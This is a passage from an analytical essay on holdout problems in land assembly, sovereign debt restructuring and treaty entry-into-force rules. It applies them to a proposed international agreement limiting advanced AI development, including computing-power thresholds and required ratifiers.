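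Free-riding also occurs in land deals. In Portillo's (2019) experiment, buyers were less likely to assemble the plots they needed when owners who had not sold benefited from a neighbouring development going ahead, because each owner then had another reason to let others sell.

Experimenters also make thresholds more credible than governments can. When all six players in a group had to join and one did not, the round ended and the other five could not go ahead. Yu (2025) shows in *A General Theory of Holdouts* that requiring unanimity solves the holdout problem if the proposer can commit to calling off the deal when anyone refuses. Governments can rarely make that commitment, because they remain free to write a new treaty with a lower threshold.

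### Differences between laboratories and treaties

In these experiments, every player counts equally toward the threshold, even when some benefit more than others. McEvoy and colleagues gave some players 5 points per contribution and others 4, which had little effect on how often agreements formed. The experiments therefore can't show how a group would respond if one member's refusal suddenly made another's participation essential, as the American withdrawal made Russia's under Kyoto.

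Each participant also decides alone, whereas an American president may need the votes of 67 senators to join a treaty. Domestic approval could therefore make real bargains harder than laboratory ones. Linked issues could make them easier. Players can offer only points, and a point is usually worth no more to the player who receives it than to the one who gives it up. The European Union could give Russia a concession on gas prices, which Russia may have valued more than the Union did.

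The largest difference between these experiments and treaty ratification is time. Collins and Isaac gave their players 12 minutes, and Winn and McCarter's sessions lasted an hour at most. Players knew when bargaining would end and what each delay would cost. Holdout states usually face no deadline and can wait for years.

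## Holdouts in land assembly and sovereign debt

Developers and indebted governments also face holdouts, and what those holdouts received is often on public record. A developer may need every plot on a block, and a government that cannot repay its debts may need nearly all its creditors to accept less than it owes them. Both have found ways to limit what a holdout can demand, and some of these have counterparts in treaties.

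### Why later sellers can ask for more

*Sequential Bargaining, Land Assembly, and the Holdout Problem* (Miceli and Segerson, 2011) explains rising prices with a model. Suppose a developer needs two plots, each worth 100 to its owner. The completed site is worth 300 to the developer, but one plot alone is worth 60. The developer buys the plots one at a time, every sale is final, and buyer and seller split the gain from each sale equally.

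Once the developer owns the first plot, buying the second raises the value of its land from 60 to 300, a gain of 240. The second owner gives up 100, so the two split the remaining 140 equally and the price is 170. The price of the first plot doesn't affect this bargain, because the developer can't get that money back. The first owner can bargain only over the 130 that the developer expects to have left after buying the second plot, so the first plot sells for 115.

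Now suppose the completed site is worth 230. The project would still be worthwhile, since the owners value their plots at 200 in total. But the developer would expect to pay 135 for the second plot, leaving only 95 for the first. The first owner would refuse that price, so a developer who foresees this would not start the project.

The problem grows quickly with the number of plots. Suppose there are ten plots, each worth 100 to its owner and, by itself, 99 to the developer. In the model, the developer can expect a profit only if the completed site is worth more than 2,013, although any value above 1,000 would justify the project.

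This failure occurs because sales are final. If the developer can cancel earlier purchases when a later negotiation fails, the last owner can no longer exploit the developer's risk of being stuck with a useless plot. In the two-plot example, the developer and both owners then share the gain equally, and the project goes ahead even when the site is worth only 230. Option contracts, which let the developer buy later at a set price, have the same effect.

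Options protect the developer much as an entry threshold protects early ratifiers, but the last owner can still ask for a share of the gain. Even with options on all ten plots, the developer and each owner in the model would receive one-eleventh of the gain.

### What developers pay for assembled plots

*From Today's City to Tomorrow's City* (Brooks and Lutz, 2016) compares the prices of plots in Los Angeles that buyers merged with neighbouring plots and plots that buyers redeveloped alone. The properties it covers were bought for the land, not the building. Cunningham (2013) makes a similar comparison in Seattle. *Land assembly* (Fu, McMillen and Somerville, 2002) uses more than 700 sales in Hong Kong, and *Hold out in land assembly for residential development* (Boogaerts and Goeyvaerts, 2021) uses building permits in Flanders, Belgium.

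| Place | Premium on plots bought for assembly | Differences between plots |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 15–40% | Smaller plots cost more per square foot |
| Seattle | 18% | The premium falls as a plot's share of the site rises |
| Hong Kong | 14–20% | The last plot sells at a premium and earlier ones at a discount |
| Flanders | 17% on plots with buildings, none on empty ones | The last plot with a building costs about 9% more |

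The average premium alone does not prove that owners held out. Brooks and Lutz reason that if assembly were easy, developers would keep merging plots until large sites were no longer worth more per square foot than small ones. A premium therefore suggests that something is stopping them, but the obstacle could be zoning, as the American Economic Association's *Is it too hard for cities to get denser?* (2016) points out.

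The differences between plots are better evidence of holding out. The owner of a small plot can ask for a high price per square foot without adding much to the total cost, and the last owner to sell bargains when the developer is most committed. The Hong Kong discount also fits the model, in which developers pay early sellers less because they expect to pay the last one a high price.

The premiums are moderate, probably because most developers can build somewhere else. Owners in these samples may have been replaceable, like Finland under the ballast water convention, rather than indispensable, like Russia under Kyoto. The figures also provide little information about projects that failed because an owner wanted too much. Boogaerts and Goeyvaerts found that plots in planned assemblies were less likely to be redeveloped than similar single plots, which suggests that some projects did fail.

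Failed land assemblies could harm the wider housing market. Katz and Willen (2026), in *The Effect of Land Supply for New Homes on Residential Investment*, found that New England housing markets with fewer large plots had faster price growth and less building relative to that growth. Holdouts are only one of several reasons small plots stay separate.

### Secret buyers, forced sales and neighbourhood votes

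A developer can avoid holdouts by hiding the project. Disney bought land in Florida through shell companies in the 1960s, sometimes for little more than $100 an acre. Prices soared after a newspaper revealed the plan in October 1965. Kelly (2006) argues in *The Public Use Requirement in Eminent Domain Law* that secret buying can also work in cities. In West Palm Beach, Florida, two developers used twenty brokers to buy more than 300 plots from 240 owners in nine months.

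Some developers build around a holdout. Edith Macefield turned down $750,000 for her house in Seattle, and the developers redrew their plans and built a shopping mall around three sides of it.

Governments can also force owners to sell. In New London, Connecticut, a development corporation wanted to replace homes and businesses on ninety acres with offices and a hotel, and nine owners refused to sell. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the city could take the land and transfer it to private developers. The redevelopment never took place. More than forty states responded to the ruling with laws restricting such takings, according to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights.

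Kelly objects to forced sales mainly because officials cannot tell a strategic holdout from an owner who values the property more than the developer does. Suppose owners value their land at $2 million and the developer values it at $1.8 million. If an official estimates the owners' value at $1.5 million, a forced sale looks beneficial but moves the land to someone who values it less. Secret buying avoids this mistake because an owner who does not know about the project has no reason to exaggerate the land's value and sells only if the price at least matches what it is worth to them.

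In *Land Assembly Districts*, Heller and Hills (2008) proposed that the owners in a district vote on whether to sell the whole area, so that a majority could overrule a holdout, and that owners share in the profits of development. But the vote does not account for how much each owner would lose. If nine owners value their plots at 100, the tenth values its plot at 800, and a developer offers 150 for each, the nine will vote to sell even though the owners as a group would lose.

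### Why a creditor refuses a write-down

Suppose a government owes ten creditors 100 each but can pay only 600 in total. Without a deal, a long crisis would leave each creditor with 30. The government therefore offers each of them new bonds worth 50 in exchange for the old ones.

| Creditors that refuse | Cost of paying them in full | Cost of paying the rest 50 each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
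| 1 | 100 | 450 | 550 |
| 2 | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| 3 | 300 | 350 | 650 |

The government can afford to pay up to two holdouts in full, so every creditor would like to be one of them. If three refuse, the deal fails. As in the ten-state example, the outsiders do best because the others make the sacrifice.

A government can reassure creditors with a minimum participation condition, which cancels the exchange unless holders of a set share of the debt accept. This works like an entry threshold. In the example, an 80 per cent condition would let any eight of the ten creditors complete the deal, while a 100 per cent condition would require all ten. Ecuador and Ukraine both set an 85 per cent minimum in 2000. Governments usually keep the right to waive the condition, which can save a deal that falls slightly short but also makes the threat to cancel less believable.

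### Argentina's holdouts

Argentina defaulted in December 2001. It owed private investors bonds with a face value of $81.8 billion, according to *Argentina's Defaulted Sovereign Debt* (Hornbeck 2013). *Settling Sovereign Debt's "Trial of the Century"* (Cruces and Samples 2016) reports that more than half a million people and institutions held 150 different bonds governed by the laws of eight jurisdictions.

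After failed negotiations, Argentina made a take-it-or-leave-it offer in 2005, with no minimum participation condition. Creditors who accepted lost about 73 per cent of the value of their claims, compared with an average of 37 per cent in other government restructurings between 1978 and 2010. To convince creditors that waiting would gain them nothing, Argentina's congress passed the Lock Law, which barred the government from reopening the offer. About 76 per cent accepted.

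The threat lasted until 2009, when Congress suspended the law. In 2010 the government made a second offer on slightly worse terms, which brought in another $12.4 billion of bonds and raised total participation to 91 to 93 per cent, depending on the estimate.

Hedge funds led the remaining holdouts. They specialised in buying defaulted bonds cheaply and suing for full payment, as The Express Tribune's *Argentina pays 'vulture funds' to end debt saga* explains. The best known was NML Capital, part of Elliott Management. For years the funds won judgments they could not collect, because the law protects most government property from seizure. In late 2012, for example, NML had an Argentine navy ship detained in Ghana, but an international tribunal ordered its release.

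Elliott had more success arguing that the old bonds promised creditors equal treatment, a claim it had brought to court in October 2010. On 23 February 2012 the New York judge Thomas Griesa ruled that Argentina was breaking that promise by paying only those who had accepted the exchanges. Jones Day's *Sovereign Debt Update* recounts that he barred Argentina from paying them unless it also paid the holdouts. An appeals court upheld the ruling.

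The order took effect in June 2014, according to a timeline in Makoff (2024), *Argentina's Debt Saga 2001-2016*. Argentina had the money for its next payment to the creditors who had accepted, but it could not legally pay them because it refused to pay the holdouts, so it defaulted again. The holdouts' bonds had not changed, but the ruling meant that the other creditors could not be paid without the holdouts' consent. Similarly, the American withdrawal from Kyoto had made Russia's ratification necessary for the treaty to enter into force.

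Argentina also had a legal reason to delay a settlement. In the exchange bonds, the government had promised that if it voluntarily gave holdouts better terms before the end of 2014, it would offer the same terms to everyone who had accepted the exchange. Such a promise encourages creditors to accept early, but it can make paying a holdout later extremely expensive.

Cruces and Samples found that, for the seven bonds with the highest holdout rates, $1.7 billion of unpaid principal had meanwhile grown into claims of $4.3 billion to $7 billion. After inflation, New York's legal interest rate on overdue payments had averaged 6.6 per cent a year, about twice its level over the previous forty years.

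Mauricio Macri won the presidency in November 2015 and wanted to settle so that Argentina could borrow abroad again. Griesa helped by announcing that he would lift his order once Argentina repealed the laws that blocked a settlement and paid every litigant that had reached a deal by 29 February 2016. Litigants that missed the deadline would lose the power to block payments to other creditors. On the last day, the four largest funds agreed to accept about 75 per cent of their claims. Fortune (2016) reported that the deal still needed approval from Argentina's congress.

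The four funds were to receive $4.65 billion, according to an article by Guzman and Stiglitz (2016) that criticized the settlement. The Taipei Times (2016) reported that Argentina raised $16.5 billion in April by selling new bonds and used $9.3 billion of it to pay holdouts. By Makoff's count, Argentina had then settled 99 per cent of the defaulted debt.

Holding out was profitable. According to Cruces and Samples, the proceeds of accepting the 2005 offer were worth, by early 2016, about half of what litigants with 2008 judgments were claiming. A holdout that settled for 75 per cent of such a claim therefore received about one and a half times as much, before legal costs. Funds that had bought the bonds cheaply earned a much higher return. Full payment would have returned on average eight to thirteen times the purchase price of the seven bonds, depending on the date of the judgment, so a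 75 per cent settlement implies roughly six to ten times.

The last holdouts did not clearly gain by waiting longer. In July 2026 Bainbridge Capital settled a claim of more than $94 million for $67 million, or about 71 per cent, according to Guthrie (2026), *Duane Morris and Quinn Emanuel Secure Settlements for Holdouts*.

### How collective action clauses bind a minority

Guzman and Stiglitz called the settlement terrible news for countries facing future debt crises because it rewarded creditors for holding out. By then, new bonds already included stronger protection through collective action clauses, which let a large majority of bondholders change the payment terms for all of them, including those who vote against.

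Most government bonds issued in New York before 2003 had no clause letting a large majority of holders change the payment terms for everyone, so nobody could reduce a holder's payments without that holder's consent. Mexico issued a bond in 2003 that let holders of 75 per cent of it approve such a change, and other governments followed. But each bond series voted separately, so a fund could buy enough of one small series to block a change to it.

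Greece's 2012 debt restructuring showed the weakness of having each bond series vote separately. For bonds under Greek law, parliament imposed a single vote across all series, and the majority bound everyone. Foreign-law bonds voted series by series, and holdouts blocked the restructuring in about half of those series and Greece paid them in full.

Some governments had tried counting votes across several series while also requiring a smaller majority in each. In August 2014 the International Capital Market Association, a trade body, published model clauses that added a single vote across all series. The table applies the rules to a government with three bond series, two worth $1 billion each and one worth $200 million.

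| Rule | Approval needed | Stake that can block a change to the smallest series |
|---|---|---|
| No clause | Every holder | Any holding |
| Separate votes | 75% of each series | About $50 million |
| Two-part vote | Two-thirds of all the bonds and half of each series | About $100 million |
| Single vote (2014) | 75% of all the bonds together | About $550 million |

A single vote across series could let holders of large series impose bad terms on holders of a small one, so the model clause requires the government to make everyone the same offer, or the same choice of offers. Bonds that the government controls do not count in the vote. The association also published new equal-treatment wording, under which paying one creditor does not oblige a government to pay another.

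Argentina and Ecuador gave the new clauses their first major test in August 2020. Argentina was restructuring about $65 billion of foreign-law bonds, some with the 2014 clauses and some with an older two-part version. It initially wanted the right to decide after the vote which series to count together, so it could exclude those where too many creditors had refused. The treaty equivalent would be choosing whose emissions count toward a threshold after seeing who has ratified.

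Creditors also feared a tactic they nicknamed Pac-Man, in which Argentina could complete an exchange with the willing creditors, then hold another vote in which their new bonds helped outvote the rest. The final terms restricted both tactics. Holders of about 93.5 per cent of the bonds accepted, and the clauses raised the share exchanged to 99 per cent. In Ecuador's $17.4 billion restructuring, at least 95 per cent consented and the clauses bound the others.

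Ukraine, Ghana and Sri Lanka all completed large bond restructurings in 2024 with support of about 97 per cent or more. The clauses probably contributed to that support, since a creditor that expects to lose the vote gains nothing by refusing. But most creditors might have accepted anyway, and nobody can observe how many would have held out under the old rules.

Older bonds remain vulnerable to holdouts. In 2022 Hamilton Reserve Bank sued Sri Lanka in New York, claiming to hold more than $250 million of a $1 billion bond that had only a single-series collective action clause. A stake of that size could block the vote on that bond. The clauses also don't cover loans from banks or other governments.

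Some New York legislators wanted to fill these gaps by law. Their Sovereign Debt Stability Act would have let a government in difficulty choose between a plan that bound every creditor in a class once a supermajority of that class approved it, and a limit on what private creditors could recover. The limit was the amount the US government would recover on a similar claim under an international debt-relief effort. Supporters argued that the bill would stop holdouts from profiting at the expense of other creditors, while opponents warned that it would raise borrowing costs and drive business away from New York. The legislature did not pass the bill in its 2024 session.

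### How far the comparison with treaties holds

A state whose ratification is indispensable can ask for a share of everything the others stand to gain, just as the owner of the last plot can. But the others cannot outvote it or force it to ratify, because under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented.

Collective action clauses also rest on consent, because investors accept the voting rule when they buy the bond. States can similarly consent in advance by joining a treaty that lets a majority change its rules later.

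| Treaty | Type of change | Support needed | States the change binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Faster cuts in chemicals it already controls | Two-thirds of the parties voting, with majorities of both developed and developing countries | All parties |
| UN Charter | Any amendment | Two-thirds of members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council | All members |
| MARPOL, on pollution from ships | Technical rules | No objection from a third of the parties, or from parties with half of world tonnage | All parties except those that opt out |

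Most amendments to the IMF's rules likewise bind every member once the required majority has accepted them. Under both the Charter and the IMF's rules, at least one powerful state keeps a veto, so majority voting removes the leverage of small holdouts but not that of the largest.

The Montreal Protocol comes closest to having a collective action clause, but its majority has limited power. Its members have voted several times to speed up cuts in chemicals the protocol already covered. But to add hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, they needed a new amendment, the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which binds only the states that ratify it.

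These voting rules bind only a treaty's parties, so they cannot help a treaty that has yet to enter into force. A government that expects to lose important votes can refuse to join, and under many treaties it can withdraw later. A bondholder can sell its bond, but the voting rule then binds the buyer.

Debt holdouts are also more persistent because original creditors who would rather settle can sell their claims to funds that specialise in refusing settlements, as many of Argentina's did. A state can't sell its place on a treaty's list of required ratifiers to a more determined bargainer, so states that hold out do so for their own reasons.

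A holdout's reasons for refusing may have nothing to do with money. NML did want payment, so some sum would always have ended the dispute. Kelly thinks that owners who would refuse any reasonable price are very rare, and that developers can usually ignore the problem. The problem is harder to ignore among states, because a single state can block a treaty and some states object to what the treaty would do. An outvoted creditor still receives the same new bonds as everyone else, whereas India would have lost the very freedom to test that it was refusing to give up if a majority could have imposed the test ban on it.

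## Entry rules for restraint agreements, with AI as the test case

In a restraint agreement, parties promise not to do something, such as testing weapons or building a dangerous technology. If a single state could defeat the agreement's purpose by staying out, the others will want to require its ratification, which gives that state a veto. Negotiators have tried several ways to limit the harm such a veto can do. AI is a hard test for all of them because two countries matter far more than the rest, yet a much smaller country might still be able to exceed a limit.

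### When one abstainer can defeat the purpose

The case for requiring a state's ratification depends on what the agreement would be worth without that state. In the ten-state example, a treaty with nine members produces a total gain of 36, compared with 40 with all ten. Requiring the tenth state to ratify therefore risks losing the gain of 36 for an additional 4.

Now suppose that three rival states could each build a dangerous weapon. A state that gives it up loses 6. If all three give it up, each also gains 10 in safety, but if even one builds it, nobody is any safer. If only two gave it up, each would lose 6, so no state would accept a threshold below three.

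With a threshold of three, each state gets 4 if all ratify and 0 if any refuses. All three are indispensable, but none can free-ride, because the treaty cannot enter into force without it. One might still ask the other two for payment, since they gain 8 between them. If the holdout and the pair split the total gain of 12 equally, the payment is 2. A state less worried about the weapon is harder to bring in. If it would gain only 2 in safety, joining would leave it with a net loss of 4, so it would need at least 4 in compensation. The other two gain enough to cover this, but every state then has a reason to understate its concern.

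The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence, has drafted an agreement. Its *Summary* (2026) starts from the claim that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. On that view, every state able to build it resembles one of the three rivals.

Most agreements fall somewhere between the two examples. The test ban, for instance, kept much of its value without India.

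### What other arms treaties required

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It needed ratification only by its three original parties, the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union, and entered into force 66 days after they signed it. MIRI's full draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), points out that the treaty was easier to accept because it left out underground tests, which were difficult to detect.

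France and China never joined, and they continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty was still worth having because its three original parties had carried out nearly all earlier atmospheric tests. Those three also kept a veto over amendments. In 1991 other parties tried to extend the ban to underground tests, but the United States and Britain blocked them.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty combined a list of required states with a numerical threshold. It needed ratification by its three depositaries, the same three powers, and by 40 other states. It opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970, when the United States and the Soviet Union deposited their ratifications on the same day. A joint deposit means neither side has to go first, and China and the United States later made one for the Paris Agreement.

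No country suspected of wanting nuclear weapons could block the Non-Proliferation Treaty from entering into force. West Germany joined in 1975 and Japan in 1976. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. The treaty now has about 190 parties. If it had required those three countries to ratify, it would probably still not be in force.

A count threshold can also put pressure on a powerful state. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications, from any states. Hungary supplied the 65th in October 1996, which set entry into force for 29 April 1997. The US Senate had not yet voted. If the United States missed the date, it would have no seat on the first governing council, and its chemical companies would eventually face trade restrictions. The Senate consented on 24 April, and Russia ratified that November. Ratification required the United States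 to give up fairly little, though, because a 1985 law already required it to destroy most of its chemical weapons. The nuclear weapons prohibition treaty also uses a simple count but puts little pressure on nuclear-armed states, because they would have to give up much more to join and lose little by staying out.

| Entry rule | Example | States that can block it alone | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
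| A few named powers | Partial Test Ban Treaty | The three named powers | Other capable states can carry on |
| Named powers plus a count | Non-Proliferation Treaty | The three named powers | The states causing most concern can stay out |
| A count alone | Nuclear weapons prohibition treaty | None | It can take effect without any state that has the weapons |
| A weight with a wide margin | Paris Agreement | None at the start | Large emitters can stay out |
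| A long list of names | Comprehensive test ban | All 44 listed states | One refusal is enough to stop it |
| A waiver after a deadline | Ramaker's June 1996 formula | None permanently | The treaty may be worth little without the missing states |

### Waivers and payments agreed in advance

A waiver that lets ratifiers go ahead without a missing state reduces what that state can demand in return for its consent, but only if the ratifiers would really use the waiver.

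In the ten-state example, the seventh state was paid 13 to ratify when six states had ratified and three had refused for good. Suppose a waiver lets the six proceed without the seventh. The six would break even and the three that refused would get 6 each, so the other nine states would gain 18 in total, compared with 27 if the seventh joined. Its ratification is therefore worth only 9 to them. The seventh state would get 6 by staying out and 1 by joining, so it needs a payment of at least 5. If the two sides split the remaining 4 equally, the payment falls from 13 to 7.

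In the example of the three rivals, a waiver would change nothing, because two states would not give up the weapon while the third built it. The third could therefore ignore the deadline. Waivers suit treaties that can still work if a state abstains, and those treaties have the least need for a strict threshold.

Negotiators can also write a reward into the treaty before any state becomes pivotal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, promises members cooperation on peaceful nuclear technology. Because every member receives the benefit on the same terms, a state gains nothing by ratifying last. But the treaty also rewards states that would have joined anyway. A reward with no time limit also gives states no reason to ratify quickly. Russia waited three years to ratify Kyoto after winning extra forest credit. An offer that expired on a fixed date would do more to speed ratification, if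 governments believed nobody would extend it.

Ukraine's case shows that the form of compensation for a holdout matters. The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, a treaty to reduce their long-range nuclear weapons, in July 1991. The Soviet Union then broke up, leaving some of those weapons in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Russia would not bring START I into force until all three had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons, and Ukraine was the last to agree.

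In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send its warheads to Russia in return for fuel for its nuclear power plants, American help with dismantling, and security assurances. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 5 December 1994, and START I entered into force the same day. Ukraine and Russia had timed the first fuel deliveries to match the first warhead shipments, so neither had to trust the other for long. The security assurances offered no such protection, since they depended on what Russia did after the warheads had gone. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

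An AI agreement could tie benefits to conduct in the same way, for example by giving a state access to chips or computing services only while inspectors confirm that it is keeping to the limits.

### Who would be indispensable under a computing threshold

Computing power is an obvious weight for an AI agreement, because training the most capable systems takes large numbers of specialised chips. The following calculation is an illustration and does not describe a proposed treaty.

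The American research group Epoch AI estimates on its *Geopolitics of AI* page that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries combined.

With a threshold of 55 per cent, the United States would be both indispensable and able to meet the threshold alone, since all other countries combined have only 28 per cent. China and every other country would have no power on either the Banzhaf or Shapley–Shubik index, because none could ever be pivotal. The rule would look like Kyoto's or Paris's, but it would have the same effect as a clause making entry into force depend only on ratification by the United States.

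A 90 per cent threshold lets the agreement enter into force without states that hold up to 10 per cent of the total, which is almost exactly China's share. China is indispensable only if its share exceeds 10 per cent, and whether it does depends on which year's figures are used and how shares are counted.

| What the estimate counts | United States | China | Is China indispensable at 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|
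| Where chips have gone since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | Too close to call |
| Performance of computing clusters, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | Yes |
| Who owned the chips, end of 2025 | At least 71% | Just over 5% | No |

The second row comes from Epoch AI's database of AI supercomputers. In the last row, China's figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, and the US figure is the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The United States is indispensable at both thresholds on every measure, while China is not indispensable at the 55 per cent threshold on any of them.

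Smuggling makes China's share even harder to determine. Epoch AI estimates with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 is about 3 per cent of the world's total, and the full range is from a little over 1 per cent to about 7 per cent. Within that range alone, China could be above or below the threshold. A government would also have reason to declare its smuggled chips if it wanted a veto, or to hide them if it wanted to avoid attention.

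China's decision could then determine how much leverage other countries have. If the United States and China both joined, they would bring 82 per cent of AI chips, and supporters would need another 8 points from countries holding the remaining 18. But if China refused and held exactly 10 per cent, the treaty would need every other country with any AI chips, however few, to reach the 90 per cent threshold.

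A clause naming the United States and China would avoid these problems. It would make only those two countries indispensable, whatever measure was used. If the aim is to bind them both, naming them is better than choosing a percentage that might include both. An official list of shares would also become outdated. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and possibly only about 1 per cent by 2028.

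A state's share of computing power is also a poor guide to whether it could break a limit. Scher and colleagues propose banning any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which they calculate would take 16 H100 chips about two years. At the same rate, roughly 11,700 chips could do it in a day. That is about 0.05 per cent of the world's computing power, which Epoch AI's figures imply is equivalent to about 22 million H100s. A state with that share could break the limit in a day, even if states with 99.9 per cent had ratified.

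Such a run would not necessarily be dangerous. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low, and 50 to 100 existing models had already exceeded it by mid-2025. A run 100 times larger would take the same chips more than three months, which would give other states more time to notice. Still, a margin wide enough to remove vetoes would leave out many states with enough chips to break this limit.

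### States that control chip production

Counting chips by location also gives little weight to the countries that make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Scher and colleagues write that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory those chips need. Two of the main memory makers are South Korean.

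If drafters weighted a threshold by chip production, Taiwan's ratification would be needed to reach either 55 or 90 per cent. That could make the clause impossible to satisfy, because most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, the UN Secretary-General does not accept its ratifications, and China would object to a text that treated it as a state.

Scher and colleagues instead suggest a separate arrangement for Taiwan. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by its principles and lets inspectors into its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar agreement on chips would allow supervision of Taiwan's factories while keeping Taiwan out of the entry clause.

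The Netherlands and South Korea could ratify normally, but requiring their ratification for entry into force would add two vetoes. They would keep some leverage even if the clause left them out, because the draft agreement relies on denying chips and manufacturing equipment to outsiders and would work badly if either country kept selling to them. Supporters might have to offer something for their cooperation, as other governments did for Turkey's participation in the Paris Agreement after it had entered into force.

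Taiwan's position may also weaken, because TSMC began operating a plant in the United States in 2025. A clause that named today's chip producers could give a lasting veto to a country that no longer mattered much.

### Entry clauses in AI treaties and drafts

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024. According to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the convention enters into force about three months after its fifth ratification, provided at least three of the five come from member states. The rule does not name any particular state that must ratify.

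The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan but not China. Only the European Union had ratified, on 15 May 2026 during a ministerial meeting in Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). The Union is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the convention still needs four more ratifications, including three from the Council's member states.

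Fifteen of the signatories are member states, so none of them has much leverage. Andorra, Liechtenstein, Moldova and San Marino could together bring the convention into force. Its slow progress therefore suggests low urgency or slow domestic procedures more than a holdout. The convention regulates how governments and companies use AI and does not restrict how capable AI systems may become, so it can be useful even if it starts with only a few members.

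MIRI's draft is a restraint agreement that would ban the development of superintelligence, put nearly all AI chips under inspection and restrict some research. It refers several times to its entry into force, for instance by giving parties 120 days from then to register their chips, but none of its 15 articles is devoted to how the agreement enters into force.

If negotiators adopted the text without agreeing on a rule for its entry into force, the Vienna Convention's default would require every state that took part in the negotiations to consent before the treaty took effect. Scher and colleagues present the text as an example for governments to revise, so they may have left the entry-into-force clause for later. In their commentary, they describe American and Chinese membership as necessary for any agreement to be viable, which suggests a clause naming both states as required ratifiers.

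The draft does name China and the United States in its governance rules. They would be the first members of an Executive Council, where each could veto decisions by the technical body that sets the detailed limits. Amendments would take effect once the council agreed on them, without ratification by other parties. Smaller states could therefore hold up changes only by threatening to leave, while China and the United States would keep their vetoes for as long as the agreement lasted.

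*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, is a companion to a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It would create a council of 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. The council would decide most matters by majority, so no member could veto those decisions, but every party would have to accept an amendment. The closing articles, where treaties usually set out how they enter into force, cover amendments, withdrawal and duration but not entry.

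The annotations defend the five reserved seats by arguing that the Non-Proliferation Treaty would probably have failed without the five original nuclear-weapon states as central partners. The treaty's history does not support this, because France and China joined only in 1992, 22 years after the treaty entered into force, and the entry clause had not required ratification by either. That history is better evidence for naming a few essential powers and letting other important states join later.

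### Companies as holdouts

A company can lobby legislators to reject a treaty, but it cannot withhold ratification itself. The treaty binds states, which can then compel the companies under their control. Scher and colleagues cite the laws the United States passed to make companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol. They also suggest that the government could use eminent domain, its power to take private property in return for compensation, to gather AI chips in monitored facilities.

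*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence may become and require safeguards before each step up. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The quoted words apply to every leading developer but do not make any developer's commitment depend on the others'.

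Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan describes a version of the idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in which labs could each adopt common limits and promise not to pass one until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan offered to collaborate on shared measures but saw drawbacks in one of Pachocki's suggestions, which was to base a limit on how well a model predicts text.

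Under Pachocki's version, a lab's promise depends on its own safety progress, not on how many rivals have made the same promise, so no company can stop the others from starting. But a lab that reaches a limit and waits has no protection against a rival that never joined.

An entry threshold could provide that protection. For example, the limits might bind nobody until the five leading labs had accepted them. A company that wants to stop only if its rivals do could then join safely. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops AI, has indicated that he takes part in the race because he believes it would happen without him. If he means it, he might accept such a rule. But the rule would give each of the five labs a veto, and competition law may limit what rivals can promise one another.

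Drafters would also have to decide which companies count. Five American companies own 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, an average of about 14 per cent each. If entry into force required companies with 90 per cent of that computing power to join, at least one of the five could block it by staying out. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, OpenAI from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI. A threshold based on chip ownership would therefore give little weight to the two companies whose leaders are discussing the limits.

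### Which states should go first

Scher and colleagues want China and the United States to lead. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the limits elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. On these estimates, adding China to an American pause gains much more time than adding any other country. They expect the two countries to bring in nearly all other states by offering access to AI infrastructure and security benefits and, if necessary, imposing economic sanctions.

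A short list also requires fewer consents. In the earlier model, where holdouts set their prices separately, the chance of a deal is one in three with two holdouts and one in ten with nine. Those exact odds do not apply here, because the model separates buyers from holdouts and China and the United States would each be both. But having fewer vetoes would probably still make a deal more likely.

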